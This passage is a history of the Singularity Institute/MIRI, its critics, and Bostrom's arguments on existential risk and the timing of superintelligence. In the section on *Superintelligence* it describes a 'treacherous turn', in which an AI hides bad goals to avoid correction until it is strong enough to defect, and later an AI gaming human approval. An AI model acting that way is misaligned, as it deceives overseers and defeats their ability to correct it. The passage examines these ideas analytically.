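Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, told Yudkowsky in a blog comment that trying to solve Friendliness before building AI was risky. He expected that anyone who tried this without a concrete AI design would miss important things. He also thought solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a team that insisted on doing it first would probably lose the race. Another commenter replied that there is no point in arriving sooner unless you know that your plan leads to a good outcome. Both points seem right, and together they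 imply that the plan could succeed only if Friendliness could be solved fairly quickly or competitors were slow.

The most persistent critic was Wei Dai, a programmer whose 1998 "b-money" proposal anticipated Bitcoin. Dai agreed that superhuman AI was dangerous, but from 2004 he argued that the institute shouldn't try to build one, because it had far less money than its rivals and would be limited to designs it could make safe, while they could use whatever worked best. He suggested delaying AI and using the time to produce more geniuses through embryo selection or cloning. In *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)*, he listed other critics' alternatives, which included computer security, better laws and institutions, uploading, and AI that only answers questions. He noted that the critics hardly agreed with each other.

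In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute by then, asked Dai whether he wouldn't prefer an AI with 120 points of safety effort to one with 40. Dai wasn't sure. An AI indifferent to people might kill them all, but one that cares about human feelings and is slightly wrong about which ones are good could fill the future with suffering. If so, more safety work could make the outcome worse until the work was nearly perfect.

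Muehlhauser gave his reasons for the plan in Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). He thought the quickest route to human-level AI was probably a huge, messy combination of machine learning and narrower programs, very different from anything designed for safety from the start. That was a good forecast, and a reason to start the theoretical work early. Yudkowsky's blunter reason was that civilisation didn't seem to be dealing with the problem, so somebody had to.

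Dai reopened the argument in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025). He argued that the plan was bad even on what people knew at the time, because a small team might be unable to see some of the dangers. This was his reply to the defence he expected, that nobody could have known how hard safety would be and so it was worth trying in case it was easy. In the comments he compared the plan with cryptography, where specialists around the world spend years attacking a new cipher in public before anyone relies on it. He said a small group working quickly and in secret could never get that kind of checking, and asked how anyone would catch Yudkowsky's philosophical mistakes if he was the only philosopher on the team.

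Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that he doubted this had been the main plan. He said that in his decade around the institute's researchers, they had mostly tried to make technical progress, build a research field and help important decision-makers think more clearly. That may be true of the later years, but the statements from 2004 to 2013 clearly contradict it. Another researcher thought that nobody should build such an AI, but that if someone was going to do it anyway, it might be right to build a design that really was safe before they did. Dai replied that people tend to see themselves as careful and others as reckless.

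A commenter replying to *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* gave a third defence, recalling the argument that the plan was very bad but every other plan was even worse. This is the best of the three, because a critic of a bad plan needs a better one, and Dai's geniuses would have taken decades to grow up. But Yudkowsky had written in 2008 that being the best available project wouldn't save anyone. He could consistently spend years on research in case safety turned out to be easy, though before switching the machine on he would have to know that it really had been easy and that he hadn't missed something.

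He never faced that decision. The institute dropped the plan mainly because the technical problem proved so hard, and it now campaigns for an international halt. AI companies now make the argument. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the idea that the more responsible companies should race ahead to gain time to make AI safe before the others catch up. He thinks this is in practice the same as the openly nationalist case for speed, since proponents of both say that AI is dangerous, that they are the good guys, and that they must therefore hurry.

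### Hughes and magical thinking

In "Millennial Tendencies in Responses to Apocalyptic Threats", a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophes, James Hughes described the institute as a messianic group. He saw it as a small, almost monastic band that expected to build a godlike machine to protect humanity from evil machines, and he called this magical thinking.

Singularitarians usually answered such comparisons by saying that their predictions came from evidence, that people would cause the event and could change how it went, that the outcome was uncertain, and that believers would get no special treatment. The last two points are good replies to the Rapture comparison, but they don't fully answer Hughes, who objected to the idea that a handful of programmers would save humanity.

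The comparison to religion fits the plan of 2000 fairly well, because Yudkowsky then assumed almost on faith that the machine would be good. It fits the later version less well, because by then he insisted that nothing guaranteed a happy ending and that he didn't know how to bring one about. An argument can resemble a religious story and still be correct. The resemblance is a reason to check for wishful thinking, and Dai's questions about the plan did that better than the comparison did.

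### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

Despite his praise for *Creating Friendly AI*, Goertzel rejected the institute's central claim in October 2010. In the essay "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)", he described the idea as the belief that anyone who builds advanced AI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. He complained that nobody at the institute had set out the full argument in one place, so he put it together himself:

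1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so even an AI with roughly human values might drift into something terrible.
3. Once AI reaches a certain level, it may well improve itself so fast that nobody can stop it.
4. Such a takeoff will therefore probably end in disaster, unless it starts from a provably Friendly design.

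Goertzel answered the first step by arguing that nobody would pick a mind at random; people would design, raise and teach an AI. He doubted that values were so fragile, since human values had changed a great deal over history. He thought a very fast takeoff was possible, but unlikely before an AI had clearly reached the level of a highly intelligent person. He also doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe. He wanted researchers to build simple systems first, such as artificial toddlers and robot servants, and to develop a theory of AI ethics by studying them. People could then decide together whether to go on.

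Goertzel was right about random minds, but the institute's argument depends only on designers aiming at a small target and missing it. His point about history, like Yudkowsky's old argument from moral progress, drew only on human minds. Muehlhauser later answered the complaint about proof by describing a more modest aim than the one Goertzel had attacked. He wrote that mathematical proofs can make a system safer but can't guarantee that it is safe.

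In a 2012 dialogue with Muehlhauser, Goertzel also resisted the orthogonality thesis. He accepted that it might be possible to build a superintelligence with a stupid goal, but thought that in practice it was unlikely to keep that goal. This was a milder version of what Yudkowsky had believed in the 1990s, and it raises the same question of why a machine would choose to give up its goal.

Within days of Goertzel's 2010 essay, a LessWrong user wrote "What I would like the SIAI to publish", asking for the detailed argument that Goertzel had found missing. The institute's staff wrote longer versions of the argument over the next two years.

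Most of the disagreement is about the speed of the takeoff. If AI improves gradually, researchers can learn from weak systems and correct their mistakes, but if it improves suddenly, the lessons may come too late or may not apply to a system strong enough to resist correction. Developers have since done roughly what Goertzel recommended, building a long series of weaker systems and experimenting on them, though few have waited for a theory before building the next one. Goertzel continued working on OpenCog, an open-source AI project the institute had helped start in 2008.

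## Why reducing extinction risk came to outrank speed

Eliezer Yudkowsky turned to safety because he had changed his mind about how a superintelligence would behave. In the same years, Nick Bostrom gave transhumanists a more general reason for caution. He argued that if they wanted a posthuman future, they should worry more about losing it altogether than about how soon it would begin. They could accept this argument without giving up any of their hopes, whereas critics such as Leon Kass had told them to want less from technology.

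### Existential risk

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by how many people they threaten and whether the victims could recover. He focused on risks that are both global and final, which he called existential. A global recession doesn't qualify because people recover from it, and neither does a genocide that is final for its victims but local. An existential disaster would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

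The part about potential made the idea fit transhumanism. Bostrom described four kinds of existential disaster, with names inspired by a T. S. Eliot poem:

- In a bang, intelligent life from Earth dies out suddenly, through an accident or a deliberate act.
- In a crunch, people live on but never become posthuman.
- In a shriek, posthumans appear, but in a very narrow form. For example, the few people who control the first superintelligence might impose their own tastes on everyone.
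- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation slowly loses what makes it valuable, perhaps because minds that waste no effort on play or friendship outcompete the rest.

Under this definition, permanently giving up advanced technology is an existential disaster. A world government that stopped technological progress for good, for example, would cause a "crunch." A transhumanist could therefore take the danger seriously without agreeing with Bill Joy that some technologies should be given up.

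Bostrom listed the "bangs", or sudden disasters that would cause extinction, in rough order of probability. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in, and a badly programmed superintelligence. He thought it would be misguided to put the total chance of an existential disaster below 25%. This was a personal judgement, and the nanotechnology risk depended on assemblers that nobody has built. But he argued that even a 1% chance would deserve very serious attention.

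Nick Bostrom complained that scholars had written more about the dung fly than about the risk of human extinction. He gave two reasons why people were likely to neglect this risk. They are used to learning from accidents, but no one would survive an extinction to learn from it. Lowering the risk also benefits everyone, whoever pays for it, so each country and company has a reason to let others pay.

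Nick Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb he called "Maxipok": maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning one without an existential disaster. If molecular assemblers arrived before any defence against them, and a country refused to join a scheme to control them, he thought other states might have to use force against it. Giving one danger so much weight was itself dangerous, because a government that trusted Bill Joy's forecast of assemblers by about 2020 could have gone to war over a technology that never arrived.

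### Differential technological development

Like Max More and Ray Kurzweil, Bostrom doubted that anyone could ban a profitable technology completely. He thought people had more influence over the order in which technologies arrive. He proposed what he called differential technological development, which means trying to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. For example, vaccines and sensors should come before new biological weapons, and defences against hostile replicators should come before the replicators. The world would then spend less time exposed to dangers it has no defence against, even if every technology eventually arrives.

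This improved on the argument between Joy and his critics, who had mostly debated whether to stop. But it requires judging in advance which technologies will protect people, which can be hard. Bostrom mentioned Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice and accidentally produced one that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. Their results were useful for designing both defences and weapons.

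Bostrom put superintelligence among the technologies to speed up. He argued that people would have to face its dangers sooner or later, and that having it early would help with everything else. It could quickly design defences against nanotechnology, for example, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Yudkowsky had also wanted superintelligence to come before nanotechnology in the Plan of 1999. So in 2002 a person could put extinction risk first and still want AI soon. The conclusion changes if extra years of preparation would make the AI itself much safer, a possibility Bostrom later gave more weight.

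### "Astronomical Waste"

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with what looks like an overwhelming case for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. An advanced civilisation might get 10⁴² calculations per second from each star, and a human brain does perhaps 10¹⁷. The supercluster could therefore run about 10³⁸ human minds at once. If each lives for a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster loses 10³⁸ potential lives, or about 10²⁹ every second. Bostrom also estimated the loss if people had ordinary bodies and ten billion of them lived around each star, and it was still more than ten trillion potential lives a second.

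He then argued that a utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, should draw the opposite lesson. Let *p* be the probability that civilisation survives to settle the stars, *L* the number of years for which it could then flourish, and *d* the delay. The expected value of the future is proportional to

*p*(*L* − *d*)

Galaxies last for billions of years. If we could use their resources for one billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of the total value, about as much as we would gain by raising the chance of survival from 99% to 100%. This is the basis for Bostrom's best-known figure, that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth more than ten million years of delay. A percentage point is worth even more if survival is less likely to begin with. Raising the chance from 50% to 51% makes up for a delay of nearly twenty million years.

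The number of lives at stake makes the losses from both delay and extinction look enormous, but the choice between them depends only on how the delay compares with the length of the future. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk should be a utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four". His paper was so successful that the phrase in its title changed meaning. According to *Astronomical waste*, an entry on the EA Forum discussion site, writers who use the phrase usually mean the loss from extinction, while Bostrom had meant the loss from delay.

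The formula leaves out other threats to civilisation during the delay. If those threats together carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, delaying AI reduces the total risk only while each year of waiting cuts the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. Binder (2021) studied this kind of trade-off in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. A utilitarian who follows Bostrom therefore shouldn't wait for perfect safety, but the size of the future alone is no reason to hurry.

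### The calculation for people now alive

Many transhumanists were instead in a hurry because they and the people they loved were going to die. Bostrom addressed this in the last part of the 2003 paper by considering a "person-affecting" view, on which an action is good or bad only because of what it does to people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. On this view, extinction is terrible because it kills people, but the billions who never come to exist lose nothing.

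If nobody alive today will see the posthuman future, sudden extinction would cost each of us about 40 years of life. Bostrom thought this was comparable to the harm from poverty and disease. But he thought it would be overconfident to give life extension or a Singularity in our lifetimes less than a 1% chance, and if either happened, some of us might live vastly longer. That possibility makes extinction much worse, but it also makes delay worse, because people have to survive until the technology arrives. A person-affecting utilitarian would therefore have to balance reducing extinction risk against speed.

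Bostrom put no numbers on that balance, but a rough estimate is easy. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.7%. If a technology would end death, about that share of the people now alive would die during a one-year delay. The delay is therefore worth it only if it cuts the risk that the technology kills everyone by more than about 0.7 percentage points, and a ten-year delay only if it cuts that risk by more than about seven.

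The more dangerous the technology, the less a delay has to reduce the risk to be worthwhile, because someone who dies while waiting might not have survived the launch anyway. If the starting risk is 50%, a year's delay needs to reduce it by only about 0.37 percentage points.

For a utilitarian who assumes a billion-year future and no other dangers, a year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces extinction risk by at least one ten-millionth of a percentage point. The two views therefore differ by a factor of about seven million.

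The rough version simplifies a great deal. It assumes that the technology reaches everybody at once and ends all death, and that failure kills everybody at once. It treats every death as an equal loss, which makes sense only if everyone would otherwise have lived indefinitely. It leaves out children born during the delay and new dangers that waiting creates. If the technology added only a couple of decades to life, people who died waiting would lose much less, so avoiding delay would justify less risk.

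Bostrom's argument for safety fit transhumanist values only for those who cared about future people as well as present ones. Someone who had become a transhumanist mainly in the hope of not dying could reasonably reject it. Bostrom had recognized this in the 2002 paper. He left open whether a good future has to include most of the people now alive, but wrote that if it does, even a smooth transition eighty years away would count as an existential disaster, with 150,000 deaths a day as part of it.

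### Objections to the argument from future people

Many philosophers deny that it is bad for happy people never to exist, since there is nobody for it to be bad for. Anyone who simply adds up well-being also has to accept what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with wonderful lives. Bostrom replied that he needed only a weaker claim, that some significant part of what makes the future good adds up across people and doesn't fade with time. That claim is compatible with many views besides utilitarianism, but not with discounting the future at a steady rate. At a discount rate of 1% a year, postponing everything by a year reduces its value by 1%, so lowering extinction risk by one percentage point is worth about one year of delay instead of ten million.

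Another worry is that people can use such huge numbers to justify almost anything. In 2013 Bostrom calculated that Earth alone could support at least 10¹⁶ more lives, so that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth a hundred million lives. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who generally shared Bostrom's concern about AI, wrote in 2016 that he felt extremely uneasy at the thought of politicians taking such claims literally.

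Bostrom can answer that the risks themselves aren't tiny. He put them at 25% or more, which is high enough to worry about without any unusual arithmetic. But one donor or researcher may be able to reduce them only very slightly, and it is hard to know even whether their work helps. The Singularity Institute's founders believed they were reducing the risk from nanotechnology, but Yudkowsky later said their design would have killed everyone if it had worked.

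Reducing extinction risk outranks speed even if, as some people suspect, no one ever settles other galaxies. If humanity's future lasts only a million years, all of them on Earth, lowering the risk by one percentage point is still worth a delay of ten thousand years.

The philosopher David Thorstad has raised a more difficult problem. If the risk of extinction stays at 0.1% a year for ever, civilisation can expect to last only about a thousand years, and raising the chance of survival now by one percentage point is worth only ten years. Bostrom's figure of millions of years depends on the danger falling to almost nothing after the next few centuries. He hoped that superintelligence would bring that about, so the argument for safety depends on some of the same optimistic forecasts as the argument for speed.

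The case for putting existential risk ahead of poverty or climate change also depends on how likely disaster is. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that many people who make this case name AI as the leading risk of the century, so weaknesses in the arguments about AI weaken the wider case.

### The Future of Humanity Institute and *Superintelligence*

In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, funded at first mainly by a donation from the entrepreneur James Martin, according to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*. Two other regulars from the Extropians' list worked with him there, Anders Sandberg as a research fellow and Robin Hanson as a research associate, according to LessWrong's *Future of Humanity Institute*. They still worked on the old transhumanist subjects, and in 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom published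 a long technical study of uploading.

That summer the institute held a conference on global catastrophes and asked participants to estimate the probability of human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 19% overall, with 5% each for superintelligent AI and nanotechnological weapons. People who attend a conference on catastrophes are not a neutral sample, but the result shows how far AI had risen among the concerns of Bostrom's circle.

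Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the fourth item on his 2002 list the main problem. He argued at length, much as Yudkowsky had, that a superintelligence could become too powerful to stop and that programmers would find it very hard to give it a safe goal.

He also described a "treacherous turn", in which a weak AI with bad goals behaves well because its makers would otherwise correct it, then stops once it is strong enough that they can't. If that is right, Ben Goertzel's preferred approach of building simple AIs and learning from them could produce years of reassuring evidence right up to a disaster. The argument is a good reason not to rely on behaviour alone, but it depends on an AI planning ahead and hiding its aims before anyone can detect or correct them, and the book couldn't show how likely that was. Researchers published the key paper behind today's language models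 only in 2017 (Quillette, 2024).

Bostrom still preferred superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, but he now stressed that a later date would leave more time to work out how to control it. He also recognised that people would die in the meantime. *Superintelligence 27*, from an online reading group, summarises his view that the person-affecting perspective, which focuses on people who already exist, favours speed. Bostrom's book became a bestseller, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates recommended it, but few readers remembered this argument.

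Concern about existential risk brought in far more money than the transhumanist associations had ever raised. By July 2022 the Future of Humanity Institute had received over $20 million from Open Philanthropy, a large funder linked to effective altruism, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute*. The institute was less successful within Oxford, where the philosophy faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, later decided not to renew its staff's contracts, and closed it in April 2024. Sandberg (2024) called his final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an epitaph.

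### Bostrom's return to existing people

In February 2026 Bostrom surprised many of his readers with *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), in which he largely favoured building superintelligence soon. He took up the person-affecting view, for which he had given no numbers in 2003. He compared superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die without a great advance in medicine.

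His simplest model offers a choice between launching now and never launching. People have 40 years left on average. He assumed that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

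That holds for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence raised the average only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

People can also wait while AI gets safer. Bostrom assumed that the risk at launch starts at *p*₀ and falls by a fixed fraction each year, at a continuous rate *r*. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one. The best time to wait is then

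*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or no time at all if this is negative. These are some of his results:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk at the start | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of its current level | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

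A long wait makes sense when the starting risk is high and safety improves at a moderate rate. If safety improves very slowly, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it improves very fast, a short wait is enough.

Bostrom's model overstates the number of deaths in the first years of delay, so it produces too short a wait. It turns an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. But death rates are low for most of life and rise steeply at the end, and Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the population a year. The model therefore counts about three times as many deaths in those first years as would really occur. With 0.75% in the formula, the eight-month wait in the table becomes about eleven years. That is a little too long, because the people now alive will die at a higher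 rate as they age, but the wait would still be roughly ten years rather than eight months.

Bostrom tried several refinements. Discounting the future by 3% a year lengthens many of the waits, and assuming that life after superintelligence would be better as well as longer shortens them. People who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch, so giving them extra weight also favours speed. A breakthrough of the kind SENS had promised, against ageing and without superintelligence, would favour waiting. In one of his examples, slowing age-related decline by 90% would let most people wait fifty years for a much safer machine.

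He also distinguished the time needed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) from any pause before deploying it widely. He expected safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can test the real system and use it to help them. He therefore concluded that the best plan was often to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). This conclusion follows almost directly from his assumption about when research goes fastest, which he supported with plausible reasons but no measurements.

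He found a pause most attractive when a leading company uses its own lead to slow down, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. He worried that a government ban might last forever, push the work into secret or military projects, or let computing power build up so that progress would be dangerously sudden when the ban ended. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), another model of when to slow down, has to set aside this build-up of computing power in its simplest form. It compares the danger still ahead, which more research could reduce, with the danger of standing still, and assumes that a lab resumes exactly where it left off, although in reality a lab that waits has more computing power when it starts again.

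The critics mostly disputed the moral basis of the calculation rather than its arithmetic. In the comments on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit argued that besides long and pleasant lives, existing people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that Bostrom's main calculation leaves this out. Bostrom had briefly discussed love for relatives, but thought it roughly cancelled out because young people also want their parents to live.

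That covers only relatives who are already alive. Another commenter pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of its own immortality. A defender answered that people do put the living first, and cited a survey in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. But people can care less about future generations and still care whether they exist, and only complete indifference to their existence would justify leaving them out altogether.

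Bostrom replied that he wasn't endorsing the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thought it might be part of a more plausible view and was worth studying separately, as he had studied the opposite view in earlier papers. This is a fair defence of the method, and he repeated the limitation at the start of the paper's conclusion. But a few lines later he called surgery "the appropriate analogy" without qualification, and that sentence is easy to quote by itself. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, accused him of setting up a way to deny responsibility for advice that policymakers might follow.

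Häggström also complained that the paper never mentions consent. Unlike a patient deciding whether to have surgery, whoever launches a superintelligence chooses for everyone. He thought a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. Bostrom replied to a similar comment that one can work out what a decision would mean for people without settling who should make it.

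## Conferences, donors and new careers, 2006–2015

By 2006 the Singularity Institute believed that careless work on AI could end the human race, but hardly anyone had heard of the institute. It looked for supporters through an annual conference about the future and a blog about how to think clearly. The conference drew the crowds and the press, but the blog was better at finding people who would give money or do research.

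### The Singularity Summit

The first Singularity Summit took place at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded the press release to the Extropians' mailing list in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*. Ray Kurzweil gave the keynote, and the other speakers included familiar figures such as Nick Bostrom, Eric Drexler, Christine Peterson, Max More and John Smart. The organisers also invited critics, including the environmental writer Bill McKibben, who opposed human enhancement and took part from Maine as a life-size 3D image.

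Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program was the official host of the Singularity Summit. The sponsors included the Stanford Transhumanist Association and Clarium Capital, Peter Thiel's hedge fund. Entry was free. The event had about 1,800 seats, according to an online listing, *Singularity Summit at Stanford* (michaelroyames, 2006).

*SIAI—An Examination*, a LessWrong reader's review of the Institute's tax filings, reports that the Institute began charging for the Summit in 2008. The 2007 Summit had cost it $101,577. More than 800 people attended the 2009 Summit in New York, where a weekend ticket cost $498, according to *Machine Intelligence*, a report for *Forbes* (Myers, 2009). Aubrey de Grey and the philosopher David Chalmers spoke there, and Chalmers then wrote a long academic paper on the intelligence explosion. The Lifeboat Foundation advertised tickets for what seems to have been the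 next Summit at $485 to $685. The Summit made a surplus in 2010 and drew about 1,000 people in 2011, six times as many as the Extropy Institute's 1997 conference.

Thiel paid for much of the Institute's other work. He gave $125,000 in 2007. In early 2011 Karnofsky (2011), whose charity evaluator GiveWell was considering the Institute, published notes from an interview with its staff. The staff said the Institute spent about $500,000 a year and had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from Thiel. He therefore supplied between a third and a half of its income that year.

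Thiel may not have agreed with the organisation he was funding. Holden Karnofsky, who had watched him speak at the Summits, thought he wanted all kinds of innovation to go faster. That is hard to reconcile with the view that advanced AI will be a catastrophe unless somebody first solves a very difficult problem. Opinions in the audience were similarly mixed. Speakers talked about robotics, regenerative medicine and other subjects that interested them, and only a few talks each year dealt with the danger of AI.

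### Singularity University

According to NASA (2009), Kurzweil founded Singularity University in September 2008 with several others, including Peter Diamandis, who ran the X Prize Foundation, and Pete Worden, the director of NASA's Ames Research Center. Diamandis got the idea from reading *The Singularity Is Near*. The school rented space at Ames, in Silicon Valley, and despite its name was not an accredited university.

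Singularity University offered a nine-week summer course for $25,000. Students spent three weeks on ten subjects, including AI and biotechnology, and three weeks on one of the ten, then worked in teams on a project meant to help a very large number of people. Google contributed $1 million, according to Digital Trends' *From Google And NASA, Singularity U*, and Nokia, Autodesk and Genentech also backed it. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places in the first class, according to SpaceRef's *Singularity University Launches Inaugural Summer Program at Moffett Field*. By comparison, the World Transhumanist Association had taken years to reach a few thousand members.

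The Institute and the University both had "Singularity" in their names, were in the same neighbourhood and had ties to Kurzweil, but they had little else in common. *The Singularity Wars*, a short history by a supporter of the Institute, attributes this to the word's different meanings, since Yudkowsky meant the intelligence explosion and Kurzweil meant accelerating change. That explanation overstates the University's connection to Kurzweil's Singularity, which was decades away. The University mostly taught managers and entrepreneurs about technology due in the next few years, which Yudkowsky called "technoyay".

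### The sale of the name

In December 2012 Singularity University bought the Singularity Summit from the Singularity Institute. Singularity University (2012) announced that the deal included the Institute's brand and the web address singularity.org, but did not give a price. In the Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, told supporters that most of the money would go into a fund for a "Friendly AI team". He wrote that after twelve years spent largely on building a movement, it was time to say "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research".

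The Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, at the end of January 2013, with the immediate aim of stopping people from confusing it with the University. MIRI (2013) also explained that researchers had said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name. Supporters seem to have been relieved. One commenter on *The Singularity Wars* had found it bizarre that the Institute gave stage time to people who didn't really agree with it, and expected to donate more now that the Institute had stopped doing so.

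In its strategy for the year, MIRI (2013) said it would put much less effort into reaching the public. It doubted that more publicity would achieve much, and Oxford and Cambridge had begun to do the same work with a prestige it couldn't match. It also decided to concentrate on mathematics, because few people could do good work on AI strategy and many academics rejected the subject's assumptions. Mathematicians could work on a clearly stated problem without sharing those assumptions. When MIRI posted a draft result online, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on it within hours.

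One of these problems, the "Löbian obstacle", came from the old plan for a self-improving AI. Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove that the action is safe, and it is to build a successor that works the same way. It has to trust that whatever the successor proves is true. But the logician Martin Löb had shown that if a formal system of the usual kind can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S. A system that could prove this for every statement could therefore prove anything, including falsehoods. So the AI can fully trust only a successor that reasons in a weaker system than its own, and each generation would be able to prove less than the last.

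MIRI worked on such questions in small workshops that cost about $5,000 each. At the first, in November 2012, four people found a way for a system to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. This partly avoids a related limit on what a formal language can express about the truth of its own statements. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the institute published roughly as much Friendly AI research that year as in all earlier years combined.

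This was respectable mathematics and a sensible way to win over mathematicians, but it was a poor bet on the future of AI. The problem arises for a machine that reasons by formal proof, and companies went on to build large neural networks, which don't. Muehlhauser himself had forecast that the first AI would be messy, so MIRI knew that the kind of machine it was working on might not come first.

By mid-2014, MIRI was leaving most public outreach to others. *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) named Bostrom's institute at Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, the new Future of Life Institute near Boston, and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. None of them recruited under the name of transhumanism.

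### Recruiting through rationality

Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006 with the support of the Future of Humanity Institute. For about two years Yudkowsky wrote a post almost every day, on probability, common errors of judgement, evolution, physics and ethics. In early 2009 he moved to a new site, LessWrong, where readers could write their own posts and vote on each other's.

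LessWrong was meant, in the long run, to find people who would make the Singularity safe. At first, though, Yudkowsky asked its members not to discuss the Singularity or human-level AI, so that the site would not become one more forum about them. He had set a similar limit ten years earlier, when he kept ethics off a mailing list for people who wanted a Singularity.

A commenter on *The Singularity Wars* who was close to the Institute said this was deliberate. In the commenter's account, writing about future technology had not attracted enough people who could think about the future "in non-crazy ways", so Yudkowsky built a community around good thinking, and the Institute returned to AI once it had an audience that could follow the argument. The history's author had found the Institute by chance in 2005 and assumed that others would too, but agreed that the rationality work had brought in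 far more good people.

The site also reached people who would not have read a transhumanist magazine. Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, published online in chapters from 2010, sent many of its readers there. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) claimed more than 100,000 visitors a month and local groups in over 25 places, and called the rationality community "a critical source of funding and talent". In 2012 the training courses moved to a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality.

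The blogger Scott Alexander ran regular surveys of the site. About 1,200 people answered in 2012. Their average age was about 27, and roughly 90% were men. Nearly 30% worked in or studied practical computing, such as programming, and about 3% were in AI. As with the transhumanists' own surveys, the respondents were probably the keener members.

They took transhumanist ideas seriously but did little about them. Just under 4%, about 44 people, had signed up for cryonics, while about 40% were still considering it. Alexander later compared newcomers with long-standing members. Newcomers put the chance of reviving a typical cryonics patient at about 21%, and long-standing members put it at about 15%. Yet about 13% of the long-standing members had signed up, and none of the newcomers had. Alexander concluded that experience on the site made people less credulous but more willing to act on an idea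 with a modest chance of being right. But the people willing to sign up for cryonics may have been the ones who stayed.

The 2012 survey also asked readers of Yudkowsky's site which disaster was most likely to kill over 90% of humanity by 2100. An engineered pandemic came first with 23%. Only about 14% chose hostile AI, about the same as environmental collapse and slightly more than nuclear war. Nanotechnology, which Bostrom had put at the top of his list ten years earlier, got 4%.

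### Karnofsky's criticism

GiveWell's readers kept asking it to evaluate the Institute. When Karnofsky interviewed the staff in 2011, he accepted that a hostile superintelligence could end humanity, but he doubted that they could do anything about it. He wanted to see patents, commercial products or some other success that outsiders would recognise, and suggested speech recognition or translation software. The staff replied that publishing anything useful for building general AI might be dangerous, because someone else could use it to build one first.

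A year later, Karnofsky posted *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on LessWrong, giving three main objections that explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute.

Karnofsky began by supposing that the Institute had designed an AI to be Friendly, and that a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked its argument, which seemed airtight. He thought switching the machine on would still end in disaster more than 90% of the time. The proof might contain a mistake or define safety wrongly, the machine's model of the world might be flawed, and complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. Muehlhauser answered that the Institute also considered the project extremely dangerous, and that what mattered was whether any alternative was safer.

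Karnofsky complained that the Institute had simply assumed that any general AI would be an "agent", which works out the best action and carries it out. He distinguished this from a "tool", which works out the best action and shows it to the user. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and it has no goal that tricking the user would serve. Almost all software worked this way, so he expected advanced AI to do so too. He thought a powerful tool could even help people solve the problem of Friendliness.

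Yudkowsky replied in June 2012 that although a driver can judge a route at a glance, nobody can check every consequence of a superhuman plan to cure cancer. The machine would have to choose which consequences to mention, which would require knowing what people care about, and that is most of the original problem. If it looked for the plan that people would approve of most, it might find one that was good at winning approval. He also thought it unfair to blame the Institute for not having answered this proposal when so many people had each suggested a different one.

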